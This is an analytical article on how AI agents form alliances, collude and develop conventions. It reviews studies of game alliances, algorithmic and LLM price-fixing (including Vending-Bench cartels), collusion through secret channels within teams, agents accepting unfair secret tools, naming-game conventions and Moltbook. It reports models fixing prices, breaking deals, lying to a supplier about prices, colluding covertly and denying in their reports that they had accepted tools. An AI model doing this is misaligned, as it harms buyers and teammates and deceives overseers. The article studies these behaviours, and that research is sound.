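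The standard prompt suggested that agents form alliances, and said that deals were not binding and might change. The study therefore can't show whether agents would have looked for allies without that suggestion. *Shall We Team Up* reports that competing agents began to cooperate without explicit instruction.

### What makes an alliance hold?

In games that only one player can win, every alliance has to end. The mathematicians Hausner, Nash, Shapley and Shubik designed the four-player game So Long Sucker around this problem. *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'* (2024) describes it as a game of temporary alliances and inevitable betrayal. An alliance can still last for most of a game if its members would lose more than they gain by betraying it early.

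*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) tested formal contracts between agents in Diplomacy. The agents learned by trial and error and negotiated contracts about the next turn instead of exchanging messages in English. When the contracts were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't. Cicero, which negotiated in English, gained far less from talking, perhaps partly because its agreements weren't binding.

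The researchers then allowed agents to break contracts. An agent that accepted a deal, then chose the move that would be best for itself if its partner complied, won two to three times as often as agents that always complied. Honest agents could defend themselves by refusing further deals with cheats, but retaliation worked better. Agents that retaliated chose moves that lowered the cheat's chance of winning as well as raising their own. When most players retaliated, cheats won less often than honest agents.

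The researchers also tuned a cheating agent to play against six retaliating agents. The best version waited until it had a lot to gain and its opponents were too weak to retaliate. It kept more than 99 per cent of its contracts and won only 1 to 2 per cent more often than the others. In the games where it cheated, it first did so on average around turn 82 of 101 under one type of contract and turn 93 of 110 under the other. Skilled human players sometimes use the same strategy, and so did some of the GPT-5.1 agents in Ellawela's Avalon games.

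Retaliation also hurts the agent that retaliates. Kramár and colleagues found that retaliating agents might learn to stop, after which cheating would again benefit the cheater. In *Cooperate to Compete*, the agent that deceived most won more games than the unmodified agents, so its opponents evidently did not punish it enough to cancel the benefit of deception. The agent that kept to one partner was the most honest. Its lower win rate could be due to chance, but there is no sign that loyalty helped it win.

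Other games give betrayed players more power. In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) ran 999 games based on the television show *Survivor*, using 49 models. In each game, seven agents talk privately in pairs and vote one player out in each of five rounds. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two, so a player who betrays allies to survive may lose those allies' votes. GPT-5.5 was the strongest player, winning 68 of its 152 games, compared with about 22 expected by chance.

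Eliminated agents from a finalist's own provider were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for it than those from other providers. The effect was largest for OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points, and too small to distinguish from chance for Anthropic's. An eliminated agent can no longer win, so strategy within the game doesn't explain this preference. The players had anonymous names, which makes deliberate loyalty to a provider less likely. The voters may have favoured finalists who argued or played as they themselves would have.

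## When do AI agents collude?

Collusion is coordination among some agents that harms others or defeats the purpose of the system they work in. The standard example is a price cartel, in which sellers keep prices high together. Each member could earn more for a while by charging slightly less than the others and taking their customers. A cartel, like an alliance in Diplomacy, therefore lasts only if members who betray it would lose more later than they gain now.

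### When a cartel holds

Suppose sellers meet in the same market every round, and each values profit in a round at δ times the same profit in the round before. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient sellers. Let C be a seller's profit per round in the cartel, D its profit in a round when it undercuts the others, and N its profit per round when everyone competes. If anyone undercuts, the others compete from then on.

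Keeping to the cartel price is worth C + δC + δ²C + ..., or C/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth D now and N in every later round, or D + δN/(1 − δ). Keeping to the price is at least as good when

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

The top of the fraction is what a cheat gains in the first round. The bottom is that gain plus C − N, which is what the cheat loses in each later round. In the donation game, D is b, C is b − c and N is 0, so the threshold for direct reciprocity is c/b.

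For example, suppose 100 customers per round will pay up to $3 for an item that costs the seller $1, and they all buy from whoever is cheapest. A single seller would charge $3 and earn $200. If n identical sellers all charge $3, each earns $200/n. If one of them charges $2.99 instead, it earns $199, nearly the whole monopoly profit. Full competition drives profits to zero. The threshold is then very close to 1 − 1/n.

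| Sellers | Each seller's profit in the cartel | Lowest δ at which the cartel holds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100 | 0.5 |
| 5 | $40 | 0.8 |
| 10 | $20 | 0.9 |

Larger cartels are harder to maintain because each member gives up a larger share of the market by not cheating. At a discount factor of δ = 0.7, for example, staying in the cartel is worth $333 to one of two sellers but only $133 to one of five, while cheating brings $199 in both cases.

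The calculation assumes that the others notice the lower price within one round. If they take k rounds to notice, δᵏ replaces δ, so two sellers who need three rounds to spot a cheat must have a δ of at least 0.79 instead of 0.5. Software can check a rival's prices every few minutes and respond at once, which makes cheating less profitable.

Sellers may not form a cartel even when the condition is met, because competing in every round is also an equilibrium. To collude, they have to settle on a high price. In explicit collusion, they communicate and agree on one. In tacit collusion, they reach high prices without any agreement, for instance because each has learned that its rivals match every price cut. The law treats the two very differently, but the condition applies to both, since courts won't enforce an illegal agreement.

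### Programs that learned to charge more

The economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed in 2020 that simple programs can learn tacit collusion. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much each action will earn in each situation. Their programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market and remembered only the previous round's prices. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

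The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, and usually earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have brought. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its own price in response, and both gradually returned to the high price. This pattern of punishment and forgiveness distinguishes collusion from merely high prices. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that such programs may also keep prices high because of poor learning rather than any threat, since they stop experimenting before they discover that undercutting pays.

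Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer repeated the experiment in 2024 with language models. Agents running on GPT-4 saw the recent history of prices and profits, wrote notes to themselves and set a price. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. Seemingly harmless wording in the prompt affected prices substantially. When the prompt reminded agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, they charged less, though still more than the competitive price. The agents with the highest prices often expressed concern in their notes about starting a price war.

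A Q-learning program learns to avoid price wars by going through many of them. GPT-4 was trained on text about price wars, so it could avoid them from the start. This makes collusion more likely in a new market, where programs that learn only by trial and error would first need a long time to train.

### Different sellers and identical advisers

Experiments on pricing often use copies of the same agent in the same position, but real competitors differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used open-source language models to test how much such differences matter. Similar agents raised prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10 per cent when the agents differed in patience, and to 7 per cent when they had unequal access to data.

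The cartel condition suggests why differences in patience matter. In the example market, a seller with a share s of the cartel's profit stays in only if s is at least 1 − δ. If one of two sellers has a δ of 0.9 and the other 0.3, the patient seller needs at least 10% of the profit and the impatient one at least 70%. Under an equal split, the impatient seller would undercut the other. Giving the impatient seller 75% would satisfy both, but sellers who charge the same price divide the customers evenly by default. To split the profit unequally, they would need to take turns or set different prices, which is difficult to arrange without talking.

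Keppo and colleagues also found that adding more language-model sellers broke up collusion, as the formula predicts. Making language models compete with Q-learning programs also broke it up, but making models of different sizes compete did not. When a model with 32 billion parameters competed with one of 14 billion, one led on price and the other followed, which stabilised the high prices. If two companies buy different sizes of similar models, the difference might therefore not be enough to protect their customers.

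Collusion may be worse when sellers share a single model. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, analysed a market where two sellers take pricing advice from the same model. The model has some tendency to recommend high prices, and its "output fidelity" measures how closely its recommendations follow that tendency. Its developer periodically retrains it, which can strengthen or weaken the tendency.

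A simplified calculation, not their model, shows how shared advice can replace a threat of punishment. Suppose each seller earns 10 if both charge high prices and 4 if both charge low ones. If they differ, the high-priced seller earns 0 and the other earns 12. A seller acting alone then earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other charges. Now suppose that whichever price one seller is advised to charge, the other gets the same advice with probability r. Charging the high price then earns 10r on average, while charging the low price earns 4r + 12(1 − r). The high price earns more if r is above two-thirds, so a model that learns from its customers' results will come to recommend it. Tag-based helping worked for the same reason, since helpers did well when they were more likely than cheats to meet helpers.

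Cao and Hu likewise found a critical level of fidelity, below which the market always ends up competitive. Above it, the market can settle at either competitive or high prices, depending on the model's initial tendency. At perfect fidelity, collusion is complete unless the model starts with no tendency towards high prices. Retraining rarely, on larger batches of data, also helps collusion persist, because it averages out the random fluctuations that might end it. Companies often have good reasons to configure models to give consistent answers, but in this theory that consistency makes collusion possible.

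These results are theoretical. In the model, neither seller has to want a cartel or know that its rival uses the same adviser, and the sellers' messages would contain no signs of a deal.

Evidence from German petrol stations suggests that the software competitors use matters. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. The software was not a language model, and the researchers had to infer which stations used it from changes in their pricing.

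### Price-fixing by chat

Agents that can talk don't have to discover a high price by trial and error. In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded in an auction for eight rounds. Each buyer submitted a bid and each seller an ask without seeing the others' current offers. A matched pair traded at the midpoint, so a seller asking 70 and a buyer bidding 90 would trade at 80. A seller could raise the price by asking more, but risked losing the trade to a cheaper rival.

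The agents could message one another through a channel described to them as similar to WhatsApp. Nobody told them to use it or suggested that they coordinate. All 13 models tried to fix prices in at least some games. Sellers proposed minimum asks and urged one another not to undercut. They also took turns winning the best trade, a practical way to share profits when only one seller can make that trade in a round. A Grok 4 agent told the other sellers, "Let's rotate who gets the high bid".

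Another model, o3, scored each agent out of 10 for illegality based on the logs. The share of games with a score of 7 or more ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 reached 71 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for its chat model V3. This gap is consistent with reasoning helping a model work out that a cartel is profitable, but Grok 3 Mini reached only 30 per cent with a high level of reasoning.

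The scores measure what agents wrote, not how much prices rose compared with a market without chat. Some messages suggest that the sellers did raise prices. For example, a Claude Sonnet 4 agent told other sellers that they had pushed the clearing price from 66 to 83. The scoring model was also one of the models tested, and its own score was 51 per cent.

In a variant where sellers could not message each other, they made deals with buyers instead. A Claude Opus 4 agent and a buyer repeatedly agreed to submit an ask of 40 and a bid of 64, which guaranteed them a trade at 52. Such deals undermine a sealed auction, but in most other markets it is normal for a buyer and a seller to agree on a price. Evidence that rival sellers coordinated is more worrying, because that coordination costs buyers money.

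### Cartels on Vending-Bench

Cartels also appeared in Vending-Bench Arena, a longer simulation run by the company Andon Labs. Each model operates a vending machine at the same location as its rivals for a simulated year, ordering stock, negotiating with suppliers by email and setting its own prices. In a mid-2026 run, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could also email one another under pseudonyms.

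According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models began coordinating prices after learning that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The cartel condition describes this kind of cheating, since a seller gains most from undercutting its rivals when they have just agreed to keep prices high.

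Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. These totals aren't adjusted for how many agreements each model made. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. It later proposed minimum prices anyway, and suggested dividing up the products so that the machines wouldn't compete on them.

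Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, which competed against Opus 5.5 in four games, did not collude either. GPT-6 Sol won three of those games, so a model can do well in this market without a cartel.

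Successive Claude models have not improved steadily. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the arena. Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than earlier models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5's general behaviour as a step back towards that of the earlier models. Such large differences between successive models from one developer suggest that training is a cause. The comparison is imperfect because the opponents changed between runs, and a model's opponents also affect whether it can form a cartel.

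The models that avoided cartels did not trade honestly either. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than Opus had really paid. Refusing to collude seems to be a fairly specific habit, and it may also depend on whether a model thinks the market is real. According to Vending Times, Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson said it is unclear whether the models recognise that they are in an experiment.

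### Working against one's own team

Agents can also collude outside markets. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of agents that are all supposed to pursue one goal, such as scheduling meetings, assigning software tasks or transferring patients between hospitals. The agents talk for several rounds, then each makes the choices it controls. A formula scores the combined result and credits part of the score to each agent. Because the researchers know the formula, they can calculate the score any other choice would have produced.

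They define a group of two or more agents as collusive if its choices lower the team's score by at least a chosen amount, compared with normal operation. If a team normally scores 100, and two members coordinate in a way that reduces the score to 88, the drop is 12. To describe how far such agents have abandoned the team, the researchers treat each one as if it were maximising

(1 − λ) × the team's score + λ × the coalition's score.

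An agent with λ = 0 is loyal to the team, and one with λ = 1 cares only about the coalition. The agents don't calculate any of this. Collusion counts as "unprompted" when the instructions correspond to λ = 0 but the agents behave as if λ were above 0.

The main measure, coalition advantage, is the average regret of agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of its members. Regret here is the extra reward an agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. If two coalition members have regrets of 1 and 3, and the other two agents have regrets of 4 and 6, the averages are 2 and 5, so the coalition's advantage is 3. Separately, a language model rates the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

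The researchers tested for unprompted collusion by giving a secret channel to two agents with ordinary instructions and comparing the results with those of teams that had only a public channel. They repeated this with 19 models, and then with instructions to maximise the pair's joint reward.

| Change after adding the secret channel | Ordinary instructions | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
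| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when given a secret channel. The first column supports this only weakly, because it counts any increase, however small. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more of the 19 would rise about one time in three. 15 or more would rise about one time in 100, so the effect of the explicit instructions is much clearer.

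Coalition advantage can also rise without any harm to the team, and the secret channel affected the team's score less under ordinary instructions than when the researchers told the pair to help itself. Two agents that can talk more may coordinate better. In a sample exchange between agents with ordinary instructions, one told the other, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!", which could be ordinary teamwork. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. A second public channel for the same two agents would be a useful comparison.

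The study is more convincing about what makes deliberate collusion succeed. In the hospital task, coalitions usually achieved their aims if they included the agent that controlled shared supplies, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed. Colluders also did better when they presented bad choices to their teammates as helpful advice. Claiming authority or calling in favours sometimes backfired, because the colluders all pursued the same task and got in one another's way.

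Agents also sometimes planned in their messages to collude, then made choices that did not carry out the plan. Someone who read only the messages would overestimate collusion in those cases. With ordinary instructions, they would underestimate it, because advantage rose for many more models than the ratings did. An auditor therefore needs to check both the agents' messages and their choices.

### Accepting an unfair advantage

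Unlike Nakamura and colleagues, who gave agents a secret channel without asking, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) let agents choose whether to use secret tools in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. They offered twelve models two tools in four-player games. One was a private channel to a partner, and the other was a set of secret strategic hints for both partners. The offer described each tool as secret and unfair to the other players. An agent could refuse without penalty. If it accepted, it picked a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

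Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time. The table shows acceptance rates in per cent for six of the models, first for the channel and then for the hints.

| Model | Described as unfair | Described neutrally | With an ethical warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
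| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 3 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 / 98 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 16 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 62 / 55 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 / 0 | 58 / 90 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 49 | 0 / 0 |

The neutral description still said that the tool was private and exclusive, but did not call it unfair. Given this description, both models that had refused before often accepted. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, followed the same pattern, and some denied having accepted when only their public report was visible. A model's refusal of an offer labelled unfair is therefore poor evidence that it will recognise unfairness on its own, and anyone trying to recruit an agent into a scheme would leave out the label.

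The hints required a partner's consent, which gave agents that refused some influence. GPT-4.1 chose Claude as its partner in 97 per cent of the cases where it accepted the hints. Claude always declined, so the hints became active after only 3 per cent of offers.

The researchers then had four small models use the tools. In Liar's Bar, a bluffing game, players lay cards face down and claim what they are, and the next player may challenge the claim. Colluders challenged 30.7 per cent of the time with the private channel, compared with 97.6 per cent without it. Their scores rose from about 10 to 32 points per game, although they bluffed only slightly more often. About three-quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. Agents using the channel came up with this tactic themselves, whereas the hints told agents directly not to challenge their partners, so how agents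 responded to the hints is better evidence of obedience than of scheming.

Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right response, but a player might reasonably see the offer as part of the rules because it came from the game's designer. When the researchers removed the reference to the designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell from 100 to 52 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B's fell to zero. Most of the other models that had accepted still did so nearly every time, so the designer's apparent approval explains only part of the result.

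### Does the instruction to maximise profit explain it?

The auction agents' only explicit goal was to "maximize cumulative profit across the whole trading session". Their prompt also described them as a pure execution algorithm and said that another system handled risk checks, which could suggest that staying within the law was not their job. Vending-Bench tells its agents to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance. An agent that forms a cartel under such a prompt may only be following instructions, so these results are not evidence that models are inclined to collude. The results still matter because companies are likely to give pricing agents similar goals.

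Telling models to make as much money as they can isn't sufficient to produce collusion. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 both received this instruction, yet one formed cartels in every arena game and the other in none. In the auctions, some models earned a high illegality score nearly four times as often as others with the same goal.

Zeng and Rudzicz tested whether agents need an instruction to maximise survival and points in order to collude by removing it from the prompt. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the unfair hints fell from 100 to 14 per cent, but it still accepted the channel every time. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24 per cent for the hints and 68 per cent for the channel. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted both tools every time, and the eight open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves did not change. However, the prompt still contained the rules and the scoring system, which imply that players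 should try to win.

These differences fit the distinction between strategy and training. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 responded to the goal, as a strategic agent would. The open-weight models that accepted the unfair tools probably didn't need a goal to do so, because they also accepted every fair tool offered to all players. They may have been agreeing to whatever they were offered, a habit that training to follow instructions could produce. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused both the fair and the unfair tools. Only Qwen2.5-72B accepted the fair tools and refused the unfair ones.

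Nobody has yet run the equivalent test on the auction agents. The auction study proposes adding a firm rule to the prompt against coordinating prices. Removing the profit goal and asking the sellers only to sell their stock would be just as informative. If they still proposed minimum prices to one another, they most likely learned to do so from the many human accounts of business in which sellers do the same.

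## Do large populations of agents develop shared conventions and communities?

A convention, such as driving on the left, is a shared way of doing things that persists because everyone expects everyone else to follow it. Unlike a price cartel, it needs no threats, because nobody gains by breaking it alone. It is harder to explain how a large group settles on a convention when nobody is in charge and several options would work equally well.

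### The naming game

Researchers use the naming game, in which agents try to agree on a word for an object, to study how shared conventions form. Each agent starts with an empty list of words. In every round, a random speaker meets a random hearer and says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer doesn't know the word, it adds the word to its list. If the hearer knows it, both agents delete all their other words.

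Here is a short game with four agents:

| Round | Who speaks to whom | Word | A's list | B's list | C's list | D's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | blip | blip | blip | – | – |
| 2 | C to D | zog | blip | blip | zog | zog |
| 3 | A to C | blip | blip | blip | zog, blip | zog |
| 4 | C to B | blip | blip | blip | blip | zog |
| 5 | A to D | blip | blip | blip | blip | zog, blip |
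| 6 | D to B | blip | blip | blip | blip | blip |

In rounds 4 and 6 the speaker knew both words and happened to say "blip". With different luck, the group could have settled on "zog". Once everyone has the same single word, nobody has another one to say, so the convention lasts.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) adapted the game for language models. Groups usually consisted of 24 copies of one model. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from the same list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the results of its last five rounds. Its prompt described a game with one other player and never mentioned a group.

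Groups of agents came to use a single letter with each of the four models, three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups of 200 agents did too. But groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no measurable preference at the start. In a simpler version with only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8 per cent of the time over 10,000 trials, which is consistent with an even split. By their third round they chose it 56.3 per cent of the time, and their groups went on to favour M.

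The bias came from how agents reacted to their past rounds. After failing to match with M and then with Q, an agent went back to M 84.8 per cent of the time, but after failing with Q and then with M, it went back to Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. So individual agents were biased, but a test of their first choice could not detect it. A version of Llama 3.1 without instruction training also developed a strong bias from a neutral start, which suggests that instruction training was not the cause.

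The researchers then took groups that had long agreed on one letter and added agents that always chose the other. Once there were enough of these committed agents, everyone switched. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent of the group. For the models it ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on whether the group was using its favoured letter. The agents in that group of 48 remembered only three rounds, which may have made them easier to sway. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their less favoured letter without any committed agents.

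### Could the models be repeating what they have read?

The naming game is well known to researchers, so papers about it are probably in the models' training data. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that the agents may simply be reproducing published results. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice was best. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge.

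Barrie and Törnberg also object that the experiment's code makes agents drop their other words after a match, so agreement is nearly automatic. However, the published prompt shows an agent every letter in the pool each time, so the model can still choose a different letter after a match. Llama 3.1 repeated the successful letter 99.4 per cent of the time in the two-letter game.

In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models' answers described two players who find a match and stick to it. When the researchers asked several models whether they faced one player or a population, the models always answered one player. If agents in a large group stuck to their first successful letter, different pairs would keep different letters and the group would never agree. A model reciting the textbook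 strategy also wouldn't abandon an established convention because of a committed minority.

The reply is most convincing about the bias, because Llama 3.1 could not have learned from human text that its copies would end up preferring M to Q. It is less convincing about convergence itself. To converge, agents only need to repeat what worked and switch after a failure, and the models may well have learned both habits from human text.

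Barrie and Törnberg suggest that a completely new game would be a better test, although researchers would have to invent one that also describes human behaviour. They acknowledge that people have a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

### How group size changes the outcome

A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), replaced the letters with pairs of socially meaningful words. With two words and a memory of five rounds, an agent can have 1,365 different histories. The researchers measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups far too large to run directly. Quadir, in a university announcement of the study, puts the largest group at a million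 agents.

The groups sometimes strengthened their members' initial preference, sometimes reversed it and sometimes developed a preference when members had none. For example, individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The result also depended on the model. Agents on all four models initially chose between "her" and "his" in nearly the same way, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his".

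Larger groups were more predictable. The table shows how often GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African".

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so even a slight tendency towards one word is enough to decide it. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 55 per cent of the time has a 57 per cent chance of winning a best-of-three for heads, but is almost certain to land heads in a majority of 1,001 tosses. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Large groups of Llama agents never settled on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

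According to Quadir's announcement, a model that is safe on its own can still produce group outcomes that nobody chose, and "no amount of single-agent evaluation will reveal it". But the study's simulations used only one model's answers to different histories, which suggests that a developer could predict this kind of group behaviour by testing a single model thoroughly and then simulating the group. That would be much harder for agents that hold open-ended conversations, because nobody could list all their possible histories. The study also covered only groups of identical agents that met at random.

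### When larger groups become more selfish

Agents in the naming game all benefit from matching. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied social dilemmas instead. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write either collective or selfish strategies, then turn each strategy into a program. The programs played for 20 rounds and received the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round, but not their identities.

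The researchers simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude (collective or selfish). After each set of games, users tended to copy the choices of those who had earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0 for the lowest possible total payoff to 100 for the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
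|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 40% | 11% | 65 | 4 |
| Preventing a disaster if at least half contribute | 18% | 9% | 57 | 23 |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91 | 15 |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some, by chance, consist entirely of collective agents. Those groups earn a lot, so other users copy them. Nearly every group of 64 is mixed, and its selfish members earn more than its collective ones.

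The rules of the games also make selfishness more tempting in larger groups. In the first game, the fund doubles every contribution and divides it equally among all players, so an agent that contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. The models wrote all their strategies in advance, and the instruction to be selfish spread because it earned higher payoffs. The results therefore don't show that language models become more selfish in larger groups. Agents also couldn't tell who had defected, so they couldn't use reputation to discourage defection. Willis and colleagues recommend testing whether reputation or communication would help.

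### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in forums called submolts, much as people do on Reddit, and humans are only supposed to watch. Moltbook soon claimed about 1.5 million agents, but Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, counted only 38,830 that had posted by 8 February.

*Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents developed governance, economies, tribal identities and organised religion within three to five days, which at first looked like a new society. The best-known religion, Crustafarianism, had a Church of Molt and announced that 63 seats for prophets were still open. Some agents discussed whether they were conscious. Others wrote manifestos against humanity, although posts favourable to humans outnumbered hostile ones 21 to 1.

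The agents interacted much less than this suggests. They rarely commented on the posts of agents that had commented on theirs. This reciprocity rate was 4.1 per cent in *Agents in the Wild* and 2.9 per cent over a full month in *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found 1.09 per cent and compares it with 20 to 30 per cent in typical human social networks. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because strangers on a forum may return fewer comments than friends do. Conversations were also short, with 93.8 per cent of comments replying directly to a post rather than to another comment.

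Ming Li and colleagues tested whether agents influenced one another. They compared each agent's posts with its next ten to see whether it moved towards the topics and wording that had earned the most votes. Agents did so no more than they would have if the votes had been random. Commenting on a post also had no measurable effect on what an agent wrote afterwards.

No lasting leaders appeared. Each day a few agents attracted far more attention than the rest, but they were different agents on different days. The researchers published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received recommendations of real users or posts. On any single day, the network of comments looked much like that of a human platform, but the groups of agents within it changed almost completely from one day to the next. The study of leaders covered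 less than two weeks, though, and human communities might also need longer than that to produce lasting leaders.

Feng and colleagues found more signs of social life. In 130 of 189 submolts, a language model identified recurring types of post that looked like local norms. When automated token-trading messages flooded the site, agents in other forums complained, and one wrote that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Popular agents also tended to post more after their best-received post.

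These findings are compatible with those of Ming Li and colleagues, because an agent could post more often without changing what it writes about. They are also weaker evidence of shared norms than they first appear. Agents can produce similar posts because they have similar instructions, whereas a convention requires them to follow a pattern because others do. An agent whose best-received post came early by chance would also appear to post more after it. The complaints are better evidence, since agents made them in response to what other agents did. But people often complain about spam on forums, so the agents may have been imitating them.

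### Who started the famous episodes?

Ning Li argues that people were behind most of the episodes that made Moltbook famous. Most of its agents run on software called OpenClaw, which wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read and post. A person can also tell an agent to post at any time. Li therefore measured how irregularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 21 hours give well over 1. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting.

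Li then looked for the first agent to post about each of six widely reported themes.

| Theme | Timing of the first agent's posts |
|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular |
| Crustafarianism | Very irregular |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Very irregular |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed |
| A secret language | Too few posts to tell |
| Talk of "my human" | Too few posts to tell |

None of the six came from a clearly autonomous agent. The phrase "my human" had a simpler source in Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

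This is weak evidence on its own. Only 26.5 per cent of the agents that Li could classify counted as autonomous, so if the first agents for the four classifiable themes had been picked at random, there would have been a 29 per cent chance that none was autonomous. The first agent to mention a theme also may not have made it popular.

Li's main check on the method used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were actively running the irregular agents. However, the shutdown could have made agents look irregular. An agent with ten gaps of 4 hours and one of 48 would score about 1.6, despite otherwise posting at perfectly regular intervals. Unless Li excluded the shutdown from the calculation,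 agents that posted both before and after it would often have been misclassified as irregular.

There is stronger evidence that people had a large influence on the site in general. Li cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, and journalists who found that anyone could post as any agent. Another researcher found that several of the most popular screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in Li's data, nearly all of them on one day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, so one person was probably running all four. Such accounts also distort measurements of social life by adding thousands of comments that nobody is likely to answer.

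People therefore probably prompted at least some of the famous episodes, though the timing data can't show which. A religion that a person invented could still have become a real community if other agents had taken it up and kept it going. The agents' lack of influence on one another is a better reason than human prompting to doubt that this happened.

### What was missing?

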